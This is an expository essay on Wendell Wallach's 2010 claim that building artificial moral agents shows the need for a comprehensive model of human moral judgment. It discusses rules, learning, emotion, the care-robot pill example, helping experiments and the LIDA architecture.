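# Wendell Wallach on why machine ethics needs a full model of human moral decision making

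## Machine ethics in 2010 and what the paper claims

Machine ethics, or machine morality, is the study of how to make computers and robots take moral considerations into account when they act. Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics who had earlier run two computer consulting companies, helped shape the field. He and Colin Allen, a philosopher of mind and of science, wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), a book on how one might teach robots right from wrong. In a short article, *Robot minds and human ethics* (2010), Wallach argued that trying to build such machines shows how patchy our models of human moral judgment are, and that we need a complete one.

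### A field with few machines in it

Machine ethics had few working systems in 2010. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach called the field "a series of philosophical reflections peppered with a few experiments", and the experiments were rudimentary. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had worked with a colleague on a program that advised on informed consent in medicine. Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor had trained a simple neural network to judge whether actions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" were acceptable. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007), Wallach found the consent program promising but was unsure that it would cope with complex cases. He thought Guarini's mixed results suggested that a network would also need explicit principles, both to be accurate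 and to give any reasons for its verdicts.

Some projects got further by narrowing the task. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote a logic program for trolley problems, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Their program applied the principle of double effect, which can permit a harm as a side effect but not as a means. Ronald Arkin designed a control system to hold lethal battlefield robots to the laws of war. The philosopher Peter Danielson, who reviewed *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, cited both as good engineering. But such projects were rare. In a 2010 interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen gave two reasons: the field was young, and engineers like well-defined problems while philosophers like controversial ones. At the end of 2011, he still thought machines that follow moral principles were a remote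 prospect (*The Future of Moral Machines*, National Humanities Center).

The work grew out of a practical worry about systems acting in situations their designers had not foreseen. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) explain that hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, with different companies and teams designing its parts, so no single person may understand how the whole will respond to new inputs. They give an example from Allen's drive from Texas to California, when he did not try to use one of his credit cards until he had nearly reached the Pacific. The card company's computer flagged the account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from home and there was no trail of purchases leading up to it. Allen could not buy fuel with the card until he had explained the situation to a human agent. This was a minor inconvenience, but the three also ask how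 we would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

*Moral Machines* gives a larger example, the American power blackout of 2003, when software at the power plants began shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to step in. Wallach and Allen called the software of existing autonomous systems "ethically blind" because its decisions involve no explicit moral reasoning. Danielson accepted the urgency for power grids but not for programs that harvest personal data from the web. He wrote that the companies running these programs have no such excuse for doing without human oversight.

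### Artificial moral agents and how to build them

An artificial moral agent, or AMA, is a computer system or robot that factors moral considerations into its choices. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser coined the term in 2000. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach set the goal of designing agents that act "as if" they were moral agents, which leaves open whether any machine could be one. The word "artificial" is partly a warning, and Allen compares it to the same word in "artificial sweetener". An AMA also doesn't have to be something that can fairly be blamed. In a talk on the book, Wallach (2010) read a passage comparing AMAs to chess programs, which can win tournaments but never get credit for it.

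Wallach and Allen classified machines by how far they act without human oversight and how sensitive they are to the morally relevant features of a situation. Using these two dimensions, they distinguished operational morality, functional morality and full moral agency. A robot that brings medicines to an elderly person at home can illustrate all three. Wallach raised this case in a later talk for the Carnegie Council.

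- **Operational morality.** The designers foresaw that a patient might refuse a pill, and programmed the robot to wait ten minutes and then ring a nurse. The robot does the acceptable thing, but the designers did all the moral thinking.
- **Functional morality.** The instructions have run out: the patient seems confused today, the pill is for the heart, and the nurse does not answer. The robot can pick out those facts, weigh the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse, and act on the result.
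- **Full moral agency.** A human nurse in the same room understands what is at stake and can be held to account for the choice.

Wallach said in *The Conscience Of The Machine* that a machine needs functional morality once its designers can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs. Allen added that the distinctions are not hard and fast. He also thought that machines were gaining autonomy while very few people were working on their sensitivity.

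A designer who wants functional morality has to decide where the moral content will come from. In a top-down approach, the designer starts from a rule or ethical theory, such as the Ten Commandments, utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires moral behaviour through learning, development or simulated evolution. It tries out courses of action and receives rewards for the praiseworthy ones. Danielson, for instance, simulated evolution to study how social values emerge among artificial creatures.

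Wallach and Allen doubted that either approach alone would be enough, and favoured a hybrid that checks learned dispositions against explicit principles. Allen pictured a machine with quick, trained reactions and a slower process that reviews them. If the machine learned afterwards that it had harmed someone, it would retrain its reactions or revise its principles. He admitted that this was a very hard problem, and perhaps the point where the whole project becomes science fiction.

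Moral action may also need capacities beyond reasoning, which Wallach and Allen call supra-rational faculties. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) list emotions, sociability, empathy, a grasp of what symbols mean, an embodied relationship with the environment, consciousness, and a theory of mind, the ability to recognise that others have beliefs, desires and intentions different from one's own. They say the list is open. Moral philosophers can usually leave these faculties unmentioned because the people they write about already have them. Wallach points out that a robot has none of them until somebody builds them in. The 2010 article develops that observation.

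### The thesis and its parts

The article came out on 1 September 2010 in *Ethics and Information Technology*, volume 12, issue 3, a special issue on "Robot Ethics and Human Ethics". The table of contents, which the blog Moral Machines posted in *Special Issue of ETIN* (2010), lists Wallach's article first. It also lists two papers by Mark Coeckelbergh, on emotions and on robot rights; one by John Sullins on whether robots could be more ethical than humans on the battlefield; one by Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein on robot caregivers; and three reviews of Wallach's book *Moral Machines*. Wallach was therefore writing for readers who already knew of the book.

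His conclusion is that the attempt to build AMAs brings out something we lack and need, "a comprehensive model of how humans arrive at satisfactory moral judgments". A comprehensive model is an account of all the mechanisms that contribute to moral judgment and of how they work together. The conclusion bundles three claims that are better kept apart, because they need different support:

1. Existing models of human moral behaviour are fragmentary, because philosophers and cognitive scientists each tend to stress one mechanism.
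2. Building an AMA shows that many mechanisms have to work together.
3. We therefore need a comprehensive model of human moral judgment.

The works Wallach cites show this fragmentation. Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist, studied moral growth as growth in reasoning. David Hume and Adam Smith put moral sentiments at the centre. Gerd Gigerenzer emphasizes the rules of thumb that people use when time and information are short. Jonathan Haidt holds that quick, emotionally charged intuitions settle most cases, while John Mikhail and Marc Hauser propose an inborn moral grammar, similar to the grammar of language. Someone could accept each of these accounts as partly true and still not know how a nurse decides what to do after a patient's refusal. Wallach says only that researchers have tended to stress particular mechanisms, which seems right, though the charge of fragmentation is a little hard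 on some of them. Haidt, for example, does not rule out deliberation.

Support for the claim about building comes from the way engineers work. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* Wallach observes that we take for granted whatever lies beneath a virtue like courage or honesty. A computer scientist has to implement every underlying part of even a simple task, and a single overlooked consideration can decide whether a robot works, does nothing or does damage. Wallach then imagines what different people would want in an AMA. A moral philosopher would ask what it takes to compute Kant's theory, and an evolutionary psychologist would look for innate social propensities. A mother might insist that the machine be caring. A roboticist would want to know which sensors and memory systems it needs in order to represent the situation at all. None of them is wrong, and the builder has to fit their answers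 into one working system. (When Wallach writes in the 2010 abstract of assembling a system "from the bottom-up", he seems to mean this piece-by-piece construction, which is wider than a bottom-up approach in which the machine learns.)

According to the editorial of the special issue, the idea that robots help us to understand human ethics was already "something of a mantra" in the field. The editorial is careful to say that a working moral machine would prove nothing about how humans make moral decisions, and would at best show one way in which they could. But it also claims that if a theory of moral behaviour resists implementation, we have strong reason to think it false or unworkable. This goes too far, because the failure may lie with the engineers. In 2009, by Wallach's own account, no learning algorithm came close to the learning of very young children, and nobody took that as a refutation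 of developmental psychology.

Wallach's wording in the article is more modest than the editorial's. He says that building artificial moral agents *draws attention* to a wider array of mechanisms. On that reading, the builder lists functions that some mechanism must perform. Psychologists still have to find out what performs them in people, so the list itself should not be treated as a finding about the human mind.

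### Whose need it is

A common summary of Wallach's position is that machines must copy human moral cognition. Danielson came close to this in his review of *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He read the book as advocating that artificial moral agents follow what we know about human ethics, and found this focus "under-motivated". He argued that human ethics is general-purpose, and that a morality for one special-purpose robot may be much easier to construct. Arkin, for example, could skip the disputes of moral theory and work from the agreed international rules of war. Robots are also expendable, so self-defence is no excuse for a military robot to threaten a non-combatant, as it might be for a soldier. Danielson expected our experience with lesser moral agents such as dogs, which can follow some rules while their owners stay responsible, to be more helpful for the foreseeable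 future.

These are good reasons not to model every machine on humans, but they do not count against the 2010 article. Wallach writes there, "Moral machines need not emulate human cognitive faculties in order to function satisfactorily". He gives grounds for this in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, where he notes that robots need not share the prejudices and fears that lead people astray, and that they might consider more options than a person could. For example, a robot on a bridge above the runaway train might jump in front of it. Even in the book, Wallach and Allen found nothing wrong with Arkin's design as engineering, and presented their own interest in human cognition as an alternative.

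Once Wallach grants this, the "need" in his title must refer to what we need to understand human beings, not to what every moral machine requires. It matters to engineers only indirectly, in two ways. First, people will judge an AMA by whether it is sensitive to the considerations that inform human choices, whatever goes on inside it, so its makers have to know what those considerations are. Second, what a machine needs depends on its setting. Wallach and colleagues say that machines in constrained domains may need none of the supra-rational faculties, while machines that deal with people socially will need an array of them. A financial system, in an example from Wallach's 2007 article, can calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, but a service robot in the home will have to read the emotional states of the people it serves. He left open whether the robot would need emotions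 of its own.

Wallach is not entirely consistent on this point. In 2009 he wrote that combining the modules into a safe system requires a better understanding of "the mental mechanics of ethical decision-making" than anyone had, which nearly makes a model of human moral decision making a precondition for building the system. The 2010 wording is easier to defend. It also fits his other work that year, when he, Allen and the computer scientist Stan Franklin offered a first sketch of such a model, based on Franklin's cognitive architecture LIDA.

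### Between what is right and what people do

Wallach considers building artificial moral agents (AMAs) distinct from moral philosophy and cognitive science, though it draws on both. Trolley cases show the difference. Most people would switch the train to a side track where it kills one person and spares five, but few would push a large man off a bridge to stop it. A moral philosopher asks whether pushing him is wrong, and why, while a psychologist asks what makes people answer the two cases differently. Someone who builds a controller for driverless trains has to decide what it must detect, what information it needs about people and tracks, how long it may compute, and what it should then do. Survey results cannot settle what it should do, because a majority can be wrong, and a philosopher's verdict will not help it recognise a person on the line.

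Wallach accepts that philosophers are right to separate reasoning about what we ought to do from the study of what motivates us. But he objects that by stressing reasoning so heavily, they have helped to fragment our picture of moral decision making. Allen and colleagues made the point more sharply in 2006, arguing that anyone who insists machine ethics ignore human psychology is prematurely taking a stand on whether, for example, the right emotional reactions are part of normal moral development.

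The word "satisfactory" in Wallach's thesis makes the separation harder than he suggests. A model of how humans arrive at satisfactory moral judgments needs both psychology and a standard for telling good judgments from bad, and studying mechanisms doesn't supply that standard. Wallach and colleagues point out that intuitive judgments may be mere prejudices, such as the rejection of people outside one's group, and a complete account of the mechanisms would cover those too. Allen answers that people who disagree about theory agree surprisingly often in practice. For example, utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all think it wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. Such agreement is enough of a standard for many machines, but it helps less with the patient who refuses the pill, because decent people disagree about that case.

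## Why rules and learning fall short, and what emotion and social understanding add

Wallach's argument that rules and learning are not enough comes mostly from *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, and has four steps:

1. Rules conflict, and a machine with nothing but rules can't settle the conflicts.
2. One overriding principle would avoid the conflicts, but applying it takes a vast knowledge of the world and of people.
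3. A machine might learn what it needs, but the learning methods of 2009 fell far short of a young child's.
4. People manage because other faculties tell them what is going on and what matters. Philosophers can assume these faculties, but engineers have to build them.

Wallach concluded that a moral machine would have to combine rules, learning and the supra-rational faculties. The four steps are not equally strong.

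### Rules and calculation

Asimov's first law forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm. The second requires them to obey orders unless that would break the first, and the third requires them to protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. This ranking settles conflicts between laws, but not conflicts between two people's orders, because both orders fall under the same law. For example, a daughter might tell a care robot to wake her father for his medicine while he tells it to let him sleep. A programmer could add that the patient's word comes first, but would then need an exception for a delirious patient, and some way for the robot to recognise delirium. In 2007, Wallach drew much the same lesson from Asimov's stories. A robot would need to know the exceptions to its laws, understand something about human motives, and have a way to act when its information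 was poor.

Utilitarianism puts one principle, the greatest good for the greatest number, above all other rules. A computer applying it would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of its own actions. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen found versions of this problem in every top-down theory they considered. They call it the frame problem: the machine can't check every fact that might matter, and it can't easily determine whether it already has enough information. Allen and colleagues add that an action's consequences are essentially limitless, so a full calculation would never finish.

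Wallach concludes that one cannot reduce ethics to a simple algorithm. That seems true, but it counts less against a utilitarian machine than he suggests. A chess program looks some way ahead and estimates the outcome without following every line to the end of the game, and a moral machine could estimate the consequences of its actions in the same way. The objection still has some force, because the machine's estimates would be only as good as its knowledge of people, which the utilitarian principle doesn't supply.

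### Learning

Learning is the natural way to acquire such knowledge. Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that Guarini's neural network learned from 22 simple cases. In one, Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, which is not permissible. Guarini included in the input the fact that Jack had killed someone and the reason he did it, whereas a child has to pick such facts out of everything else happening in the room.

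The step about learning has held up least well of the four, because language models now learn a great deal about people from text. Wallach's other doubts depend less on the state of the technology. Someone has to decide what a learning system is rewarded for, and Wallach asked how anyone would specify the survival of the most moral as the goal of a simulated evolution. He also noted that greed may be essential to evolution, which would make virtue hard to evolve. Allen and colleagues also worried about raising a machine as we raise children, because the method is unreliable even with children.

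### What a care robot has to find out

The clearest example of the fourth step is a case Wallach raised but did not resolve, in which a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. Suppose the robot brings an elderly man his evening heart pill and he says no. It is instructed to deliver the pill, prevent harm and respect refusals. Before it can choose among these, it has to find out why he refused.

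The robot first has to recognise how the man feels. People show confusion, fear and pain in their faces, gestures and tone of voice, often before they put them into words. Wallach (2007) singled out confusion on the faces of elderly people as something a home robot must recognise. Without this ability, the robot can't tell whether a "no" comes from a man in pain or one who is half asleep. It also has to signal clearly to him that it is waiting for an answer. Wallach expected some resistance to machines that read emotions, because people may not want a machine to detect when they are depressed or lying. Researchers at MIT's affective computing lab, which studies machines that detect emotion, had already faced questions from ethics boards about what to tell the people they tested.

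If the patient refuses the pill and looks puzzled, a theory of mind lets the robot consider that he believes something false, such as that he took the pill at lunch. A robot without one can represent only its own view of the world, so it will treat his refusal as an objection to the drug. It may then repeat the offer or explain the benefits, which won't help. Brian Scassellati, a roboticist at Yale, was working on a theory of mind for a system modelled on a one-year-old child. Wallach cautioned that engineers build such faculties by splitting them into small tasks, and that they learn whether the theory behind the split was any good only when they put the tasks back together.

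Wallach suggests that our constant likes and dislikes set the frame for what we think is appropriate to consider, which would make emotion part of the human answer to the frame problem. A nurse who is alarmed by a patient's grey face doesn't first review everything else in the room. A robot with no equivalent of that alarm might pay as much attention to the colour of the patient's blanket as to the colour of his face. The equivalent may not have to be a feeling, though. For this patient, it might be enough to program the robot to prioritise signs of heart trouble.

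Embodiment means having a body that acts on its surroundings and responds to them. Wallach points out that people often work out what is appropriate in a social situation as they go, rather than settling it in advance. A robot at the bedside can offer a glass of water, see whether the man reaches for it, and try again in a few minutes, which a program that only receives a report of the refusal cannot do. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, goes further and counts physical embodiment among the things any machine needs to become a moral agent. That looks too strong, and embodiment has the weakest support of the faculties on Wallach's list. He allows that a lack of embodiment may not matter for driverless trains or investment programs, and even in the patient's home, a camera and a speaker could gather most of the information the robot gathers.

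Awareness here includes noticing that a routine delivery has stopped being routine. Wallach and colleagues list several such tasks: recognising an ethically significant situation, separating essential from inessential information, judging whether there is enough of it, and looking for more, all in the time available. A robot that failed to recognise the situation would log "pill refused" and go on to the next room. These tasks don't obviously require the robot to feel anything. The philosopher Steve Torrance argues that only beings that can feel are capable of the empathy that moral agency needs. Wallach and colleagues concede that if he is right, silicon machines will never get beyond "deductive empathy", which presumably means working out what the patient feels without sharing it. But they don't think that every moral challenge requires more than that.

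With these abilities the robot might see that the man is puzzled, guess that he thinks he has had his pill, and show him the full compartment in the pillbox. If he then takes the pill, the problem is solved. But he might be clear-headed and refuse the pill because it makes him dizzy. More perception won't help then, because the robot already has the relevant facts. It needs a principle for weighing his health against his right to refuse, such as accepting the refusal and telling the nurse. The added abilities help the robot see which rule applies, but they don't replace rules. An engineer may also find simpler ways to get some of the facts. For example, a sensor in the pillbox would detect a missed dose more reliably than any reading of the patient's face.

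### Four experiments on human behaviour

People don't use these faculties very consistently either. Wallach's 2010 article cites four well-known experiments on how people respond to moral and social situations, though some have held up better than others.

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to another building to record a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan and others on jobs for seminary students. An assistant told some students they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were late. The topic of the talk made no significant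 difference, and on several occasions a student on his way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, since they represent 5 of 8 students, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10. The result about the topic is even less certain. Of the students with the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, and in such a small sample that gap could be chance or a real effect. *Who helps the samaritan?* describes a later experiment that revisited the religious side of the study with Christian undergraduates. There seems to be no direct replication of the hurry effect.

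Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) planted dimes in the coin returns of public telephones and then had someone drop an armload of papers near each caller. *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975) reports that 88% of those who found a dime helped, compared with 4% of the rest. Such a large effect from ten cents should arouse suspicion, and Blevins and Murphy found no effect when they repeated the experiment in 1974. Levin and Isen had also reported that finding a dime made people more likely to post a lost letter, but FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt to repeat that in 1976. The broader idea that good moods make people more helpful has better support, because other ways of cheering people up, such as good news or soothing music, have often had that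 effect.

Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) scanned people's brains while they judged 60 dilemmas, with nine people in each of two experiments. Dilemmas like pushing the man off the bridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than dilemmas like switching the train. People who approved of the more personal kind of harm also took longer to answer, but Jonathan McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data and found that a few of the dilemmas accounted for this result. The contrast between emotion and reason also has problems, which even its chief proponents recognise, according to Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013). Cushman instead contrasts two ways of learning what to value. One attaches value directly to actions based on past experience, and the other works out an action's value from a model of what it will cause. If that is right, a machine may be able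 to learn the reaction against pushing without having emotions in any richer sense.

Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned 19 people as they played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept or reject the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Players often rejected offers of $1 or $2, and did so more often when they thought the offer came from a person than from a computer. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, an area linked to disgust. Other researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern of rejections, but the role of disgust is less certain because the insula is active in many other tasks.

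### Should a machine copy them?

Wallach and colleagues cite the seminarian and dime experiments as evidence that relatively minor changes in a situation can alter moral behaviour. A care robot's kindness should not depend on such things as finding a coin. Hurry is a harder case, because Darley and Batson offer two explanations for why hurried students didn't stop to help. Some apparently hadn't worked out, as they passed, that the man might need help. Others seemed anxious afterwards, as if they had decided to go on because the experimenter was relying on them. A builder should try to prevent the first kind of failure, but the second involves a real conflict of duties, which a robot with another patient waiting should be able to recognise.

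A few students in the study made the opposite mistake. They refused to leave the man even after he assured them that he was all right, and some insisted on carrying out their own plans, such as taking him for coffee. They paid little attention to what he said he needed. A care robot that kept pressing a clear-headed patient to take the pill would be making the same mistake.

Builders can't learn from the experiments which of these tendencies to keep, because the experiments describe what people do, and Hume warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is". In the paper with Allen and Franklin, Wallach answers that safe behaviour may depend on machines being able to reflect rationally on what we know about human psychology. The machine would consider psychological facts when making a decision, but wouldn't treat them as instructions. This respects Hume's point, but the reflection still needs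 standards from somewhere else. Wallach and his co-authors reject human behaviour as the standard. In 2007 Wallach wrote that human-like performance, which includes immoral actions, may not be acceptable in machines. Allen and colleagues had the same doubt about a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes if a judge can't tell descriptions of its actions from descriptions of a person's.

### Danielson's case for simpler machines

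Much of this may be unnecessary if most robots have narrow jobs. Danielson made a similar argument in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and one of his best examples is Pereira and Saptawijaya's program for trolley cases. Wallach and Allen saw in those cases how complex human responses to ethical questions are, but Pereira and Saptawijaya started from research by Hauser and Mikhail in which people of very different backgrounds gave similar verdicts. They found those verdicts consistent with the principle of double effect and programmed the principle. Their program can also give reasons for its choices that people understand, which Guarini's network could not. Danielson thought this undercut Wallach and Allen's doubts about top-down design.

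He is right that one well-chosen rule can accomplish a lot in a narrow domain. But trolley cases come with the facts already stated, so the program doesn't have to find out who is standing on which track. Its principle also came from research on human moral judgment, so the program still depended on part of a model of that judgment, though not a comprehensive one.

Wallach's concession about constrained domains may not cover Arkin's military robots, since a battlefield is probably not such a domain. Even a special-purpose rule can require a fairly general understanding of people. For example, the laws of war forbid attacking a soldier who is surrendering, and a robot that can't read intentions will have trouble recognizing surrender.

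Danielson's point about expendable robots is part of a wider objection that human ethics stresses the equality of all moral agents. This is a good reason to give robots different duties and fewer rights, but it has little bearing on what they need to understand. A care robot may have no right to resent an insult, but it still has to recognise that the patient who insulted it is frightened.

Wallach's concessions don't answer Danielson's remaining objection, that the human model sets a misleadingly fixed goal. Danielson's example is the "black box" data recorder. When he wrote, aircraft had them and trucks increasingly did, but few private cars did, although car crashes were the leading cause of accidental death. Companies that own truck fleets want evidence about their drivers, while people who drive their own cars have little interest in evidence that a court could use against them. So an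 engineer can't decide what to build without knowing who will be responsible when something goes wrong. Sometimes the answer is a machine that makes no moral decisions. Danielson points out that lifts are robot trains with no trolley problems, because the shaft keeps people off the track.

In the patient's home, that means asking who is responsible for his medicine before asking what a robot must understand. If a nurse is responsible, a locked pillbox that records missed doses and phones her may be better than a robot that reads faces. Wallach's concession that machines need not copy human faculties doesn't help here, because it still assumes that the machine will make the decision. He later moved closer to Danielson. In the Carnegie Council talk, he proposed that engineers treat the question of who will be responsible for a failure as part of the design specification, and he thought this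 might steer some companies towards different technology. Many machines might then never have to make a moral decision, though the patient's robot would still have to make one if the nurse didn't answer the phone.

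## How a full model would make a moral decision: the LIDA proposal

If the nurse doesn't answer the phone, the care robot has to consider the patient's puzzled face, his past refusals, the rule about respecting them and the danger to his heart together, and then choose one action. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, describe how a machine or a person might do this. The paper appeared in a special issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science* that Wallach and Franklin edited. It is Wallach's most detailed attempt at the comprehensive model he called for in the same year.

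The three wanted to outline how many mental faculties could work together in a moral decision, and to show that many moral decisions use the same mechanisms as any other decision. Their very broad definition of moral decisions makes the second aim easier to meet. They count habits and split-second reactions that express a person's values as moral decisions, and in 2011 they wrote that any choice influenced by concern for its effects on others is a moral choice. On that definition, holding a door open for someone is a moral decision, and it probably wouldn't need special mechanisms. They allow that some kinds of moral decision may need extra mechanisms, but leave those for later work.

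### Global workspace theory and LIDA

The model is based on global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988 to explain what consciousness does. Baars describes the nervous system as many specialised processes that run at the same time, most of them unconsciously. Coalitions of these processes compete for attention. The winning coalition occupies what he calls the global workspace, and its content is broadcast to all the other processes, which can then help select a response. In this theory, the broadcast content is conscious, at least in the functional sense that the whole system can use it.

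Franklin's group at the University of Memphis first built a program called IDA, which found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. LIDA extends IDA with several kinds of learning. In 2010 parts of it were running, and the group had designed most of the rest. Engineers would have to adapt LIDA to each robot, since each agent needs its own sensors, motivations and means of acting. Wallach and colleagues chose LIDA because it covers an unusually large part of human cognition, but they don't claim that it is the only architecture that could model human decisions.

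### One cycle

A LIDA agent works in short cycles. In each one it takes in its surroundings, settles on what most needs attention and selects an action. If LIDA controlled the care robot, the cycle after the patient's refusal might go like this:

1. Sensing: the robot's cameras and microphones deliver raw input, and simple detectors pick out features of it.
2. Perceptual memory: this is a network of linked nodes that stand for objects, categories, relations, situations and feelings. The features activate the nodes for the patient, the pill and the refusal. Nodes whose activation passes a threshold make up what the robot currently perceives.
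3. Workspace: the active nodes enter a short-term store and call up related memories, such as a refusal last week. Codelets, which are small special-purpose programs, assemble all this into a model of the current situation.
4. Competition for attention: other codelets search that model, each for its own kind of content, and form coalitions around what they find. One coalition might contain the refusal and the heart condition, and another the robot's low battery. The coalition with the highest activation wins.
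5. Broadcast: the winning content goes out to the whole system. It matters most to procedural memory, which stores templates for actions, each with a context and an expected result.
6. Action selection: the templates that fit the broadcast compete, and the robot carries out the winner. It might ask the patient why he doesn't want the pill.

In the LIDA model, a cycle takes about 300 milliseconds in humans. Cycles overlap, so between five and ten occur each second. Only the broadcasts and the choices of action have to happen one at a time. In an emergency, an alarm bypasses the workspace and the broadcast and triggers an action in under 50 milliseconds, so a driver may already be braking as he becomes aware of the car that cut in front of him. Wallach and his coauthors cite findings from neuroscience that are consistent with such cycles, but they say that none of this evidence is conclusive.

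In a single cycle, consciousness supplies the information, but the choice is unconscious. Wallach and his co-authors think that people make almost all their decisions this way, including moral ones. The model therefore easily accommodates Haidt's quick intuitions, and it can also represent deliberation as a process that runs over many cycles.

### How feelings carry values

Feelings are nodes in perceptual memory too. Each is either always positive or always negative, and its activation measures how strong the feeling is at that moment. A diver's distress at holding her breath too long and her relief at the next breath are therefore separate nodes. In LIDA, emotions are feelings with some cognitive content, such as embarrassment at having said the wrong thing.

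An agent acquires a value when it comes to associate something with a feeling. If the robot's node for a patient in pain has a strong link to distress, the robot will tend to act to relieve pain, even if nobody has given it a rule about pain. The link works in several ways:

- It adds activation to any coalition that includes the feeling, so the patient's pain is more likely to win attention than the low battery.
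- It adds activation to action templates that have the feeling in their context.
- It affects learning. The agent learns more from an event that comes with a strong feeling, up to a point beyond which the feeling interferes.

Feelings are LIDA's only source of motivation. Franklin and Ramamurthy wrote in 2006 that emotions provide "a common currency for values", and LIDA implements this literally by representing every consideration as an amount of activation. That makes it easy to combine respect for the man's refusal with worry about his heart. It also means that a strong enough wish can outweigh any duty, which many moral philosophers would reject. Wallach and colleagues concede that it may be simplistic to put positive and negative feelings on one scale, and they ask whether a number that represents a feeling, without any bodily sensation, would influence a choice as fully as the feeling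 itself.

Values of this kind can also be prejudices, so the agent needs a way to correct its feelings with explicit principles. In LIDA, it does this through deliberation.

### Copying the office software

Deliberation usually starts when a situation is new or seems new and no stored response fits it. The model follows William James, who in 1890 described a deliberate decision as an exchange among proposers, objectors and supporters. In LIDA, codelets that bring ideas to consciousness play these roles, and Franklin's group added a timekeeper.

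The paper's main example is an employee who has got used to Photoshop at work, where her company pays for the licence, and feels an urge to copy it onto her home computer. A proposer wins the competition for attention, and the idea of copying the program enters her mind. This starts a timer and puts the proposal into the workspace. She already associates copying with stealing, so the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory. An objector forms a coalition around the thought that copying would be stealing. When that thought reaches consciousness, it stops and resets the timer.

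Then a supporter brings up that she would use the program for company projects, and the timer starts again. An objector brings up that she would use it for personal projects too, and a supporter brings up that most of the work would be for the company. If the timer runs out before another objection, the proposal gets a large boost in action selection, and she copies the software unless a crisis intervenes.

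Two features keep deliberation from going on forever. Every proposer, objector and supporter loses some activation each time it reaches consciousness, and the timer runs for slightly less time after each restart. The proposal also calls for a higher-level process that would detect when a deliberation had gone on long enough and then choose, but nobody had implemented it.

The paper gives no figures for the example, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the timer runs for ten cycles the first time, eight the second and six the third. The objection weakens with use, so it takes three cycles to come back to mind in the first run, five in the second and seven in the third. It stops the first two runs but arrives one cycle too late for the third, and she copies the software. If the rule against stealing is strongly linked to shame, the objection might instead come back after two,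 three and four cycles, soon enough to stop all three runs. By then the arguments for copying may be too weak to restart the timer, in which case she leaves the software at work.

This is a believable picture of how people talk themselves into things. It is less convincing about how they reach *satisfactory* judgments, because the outcome depends on the strength and timing of the arguments, not on whether they are good. The rule against stealing is just as valid the third time she thinks of it as the first. In 2011, Wallach and colleagues admitted that such a process could be a mere battle of urges, but thought it counts as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. That doesn't seem to be enough, because better reasons would also have to tend to win, and nothing in the mechanism ensures that they do.

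The model has a partial remedy. A strong objection can outlast a weak proposal and force the agent to come up with a new one that addresses it. Here the obvious new proposal is to read the licence, since the paper mentions that some licences allow one user to install a program both at the office and at home. More elaborate proposals may call for imagination. The paper's example is an architect who must fit a house onto a wooded lot while saving as many trees as possible. She can try out floor plans in the workspace over many cycles and judge each by practical, aesthetic and moral criteria before anyone cuts down a tree.

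### Habits and mistakes

The agent learns from every broadcast, so each deliberation can change how it handles the next case. If the employee often applies the rule against stealing to software, she may form a new node for something like "don't copy software without a licence", with links to unpleasant feelings. Eventually the node becomes active as soon as she sees an opportunity to copy a program and inhibits the proposers before any of them can suggest copying it, so she follows the rule out of habit, without deliberating.

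Deciding that something is permitted can also become automatic. If she often works with licences that allow a second copy, she may learn to make one in a single cycle, provided she has chosen to do so after deliberation at least once. But the same process could presumably make acting on a bad excuse a habit, if the excuse worked once and met no objection afterwards.

The model's protection against this is a codelet that compares results with expectations. The agent creates one with each action, and it becomes strongly active if the outcome differs from the prediction. Attention to the mismatch then makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the action. This would work well for a care robot that expected its patient to calm down and instead saw him become upset, but it wouldn't help much in the software case. The employee expects a working copy of Photoshop at home and gets one, so there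 is no mismatch, and she learns that copying works. To learn that it was wrong, she would need moral expectations about the outcome, and the paper doesn't explain where she would get them.

Wallach and colleagues acknowledge this sort of gap. They call LIDA morally neutral and say that an agent built on it, like a human being, may act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs. They also note that in 2010 LIDA had no theory of mind, although Franklin and a co-author had suggested how to build one from the existing modules. The group had put off language until the rest of the model was running. Nobody knew whether the design would scale up to complex situations, or whether proposers and objectors were too simple to represent a real conflict between rules.

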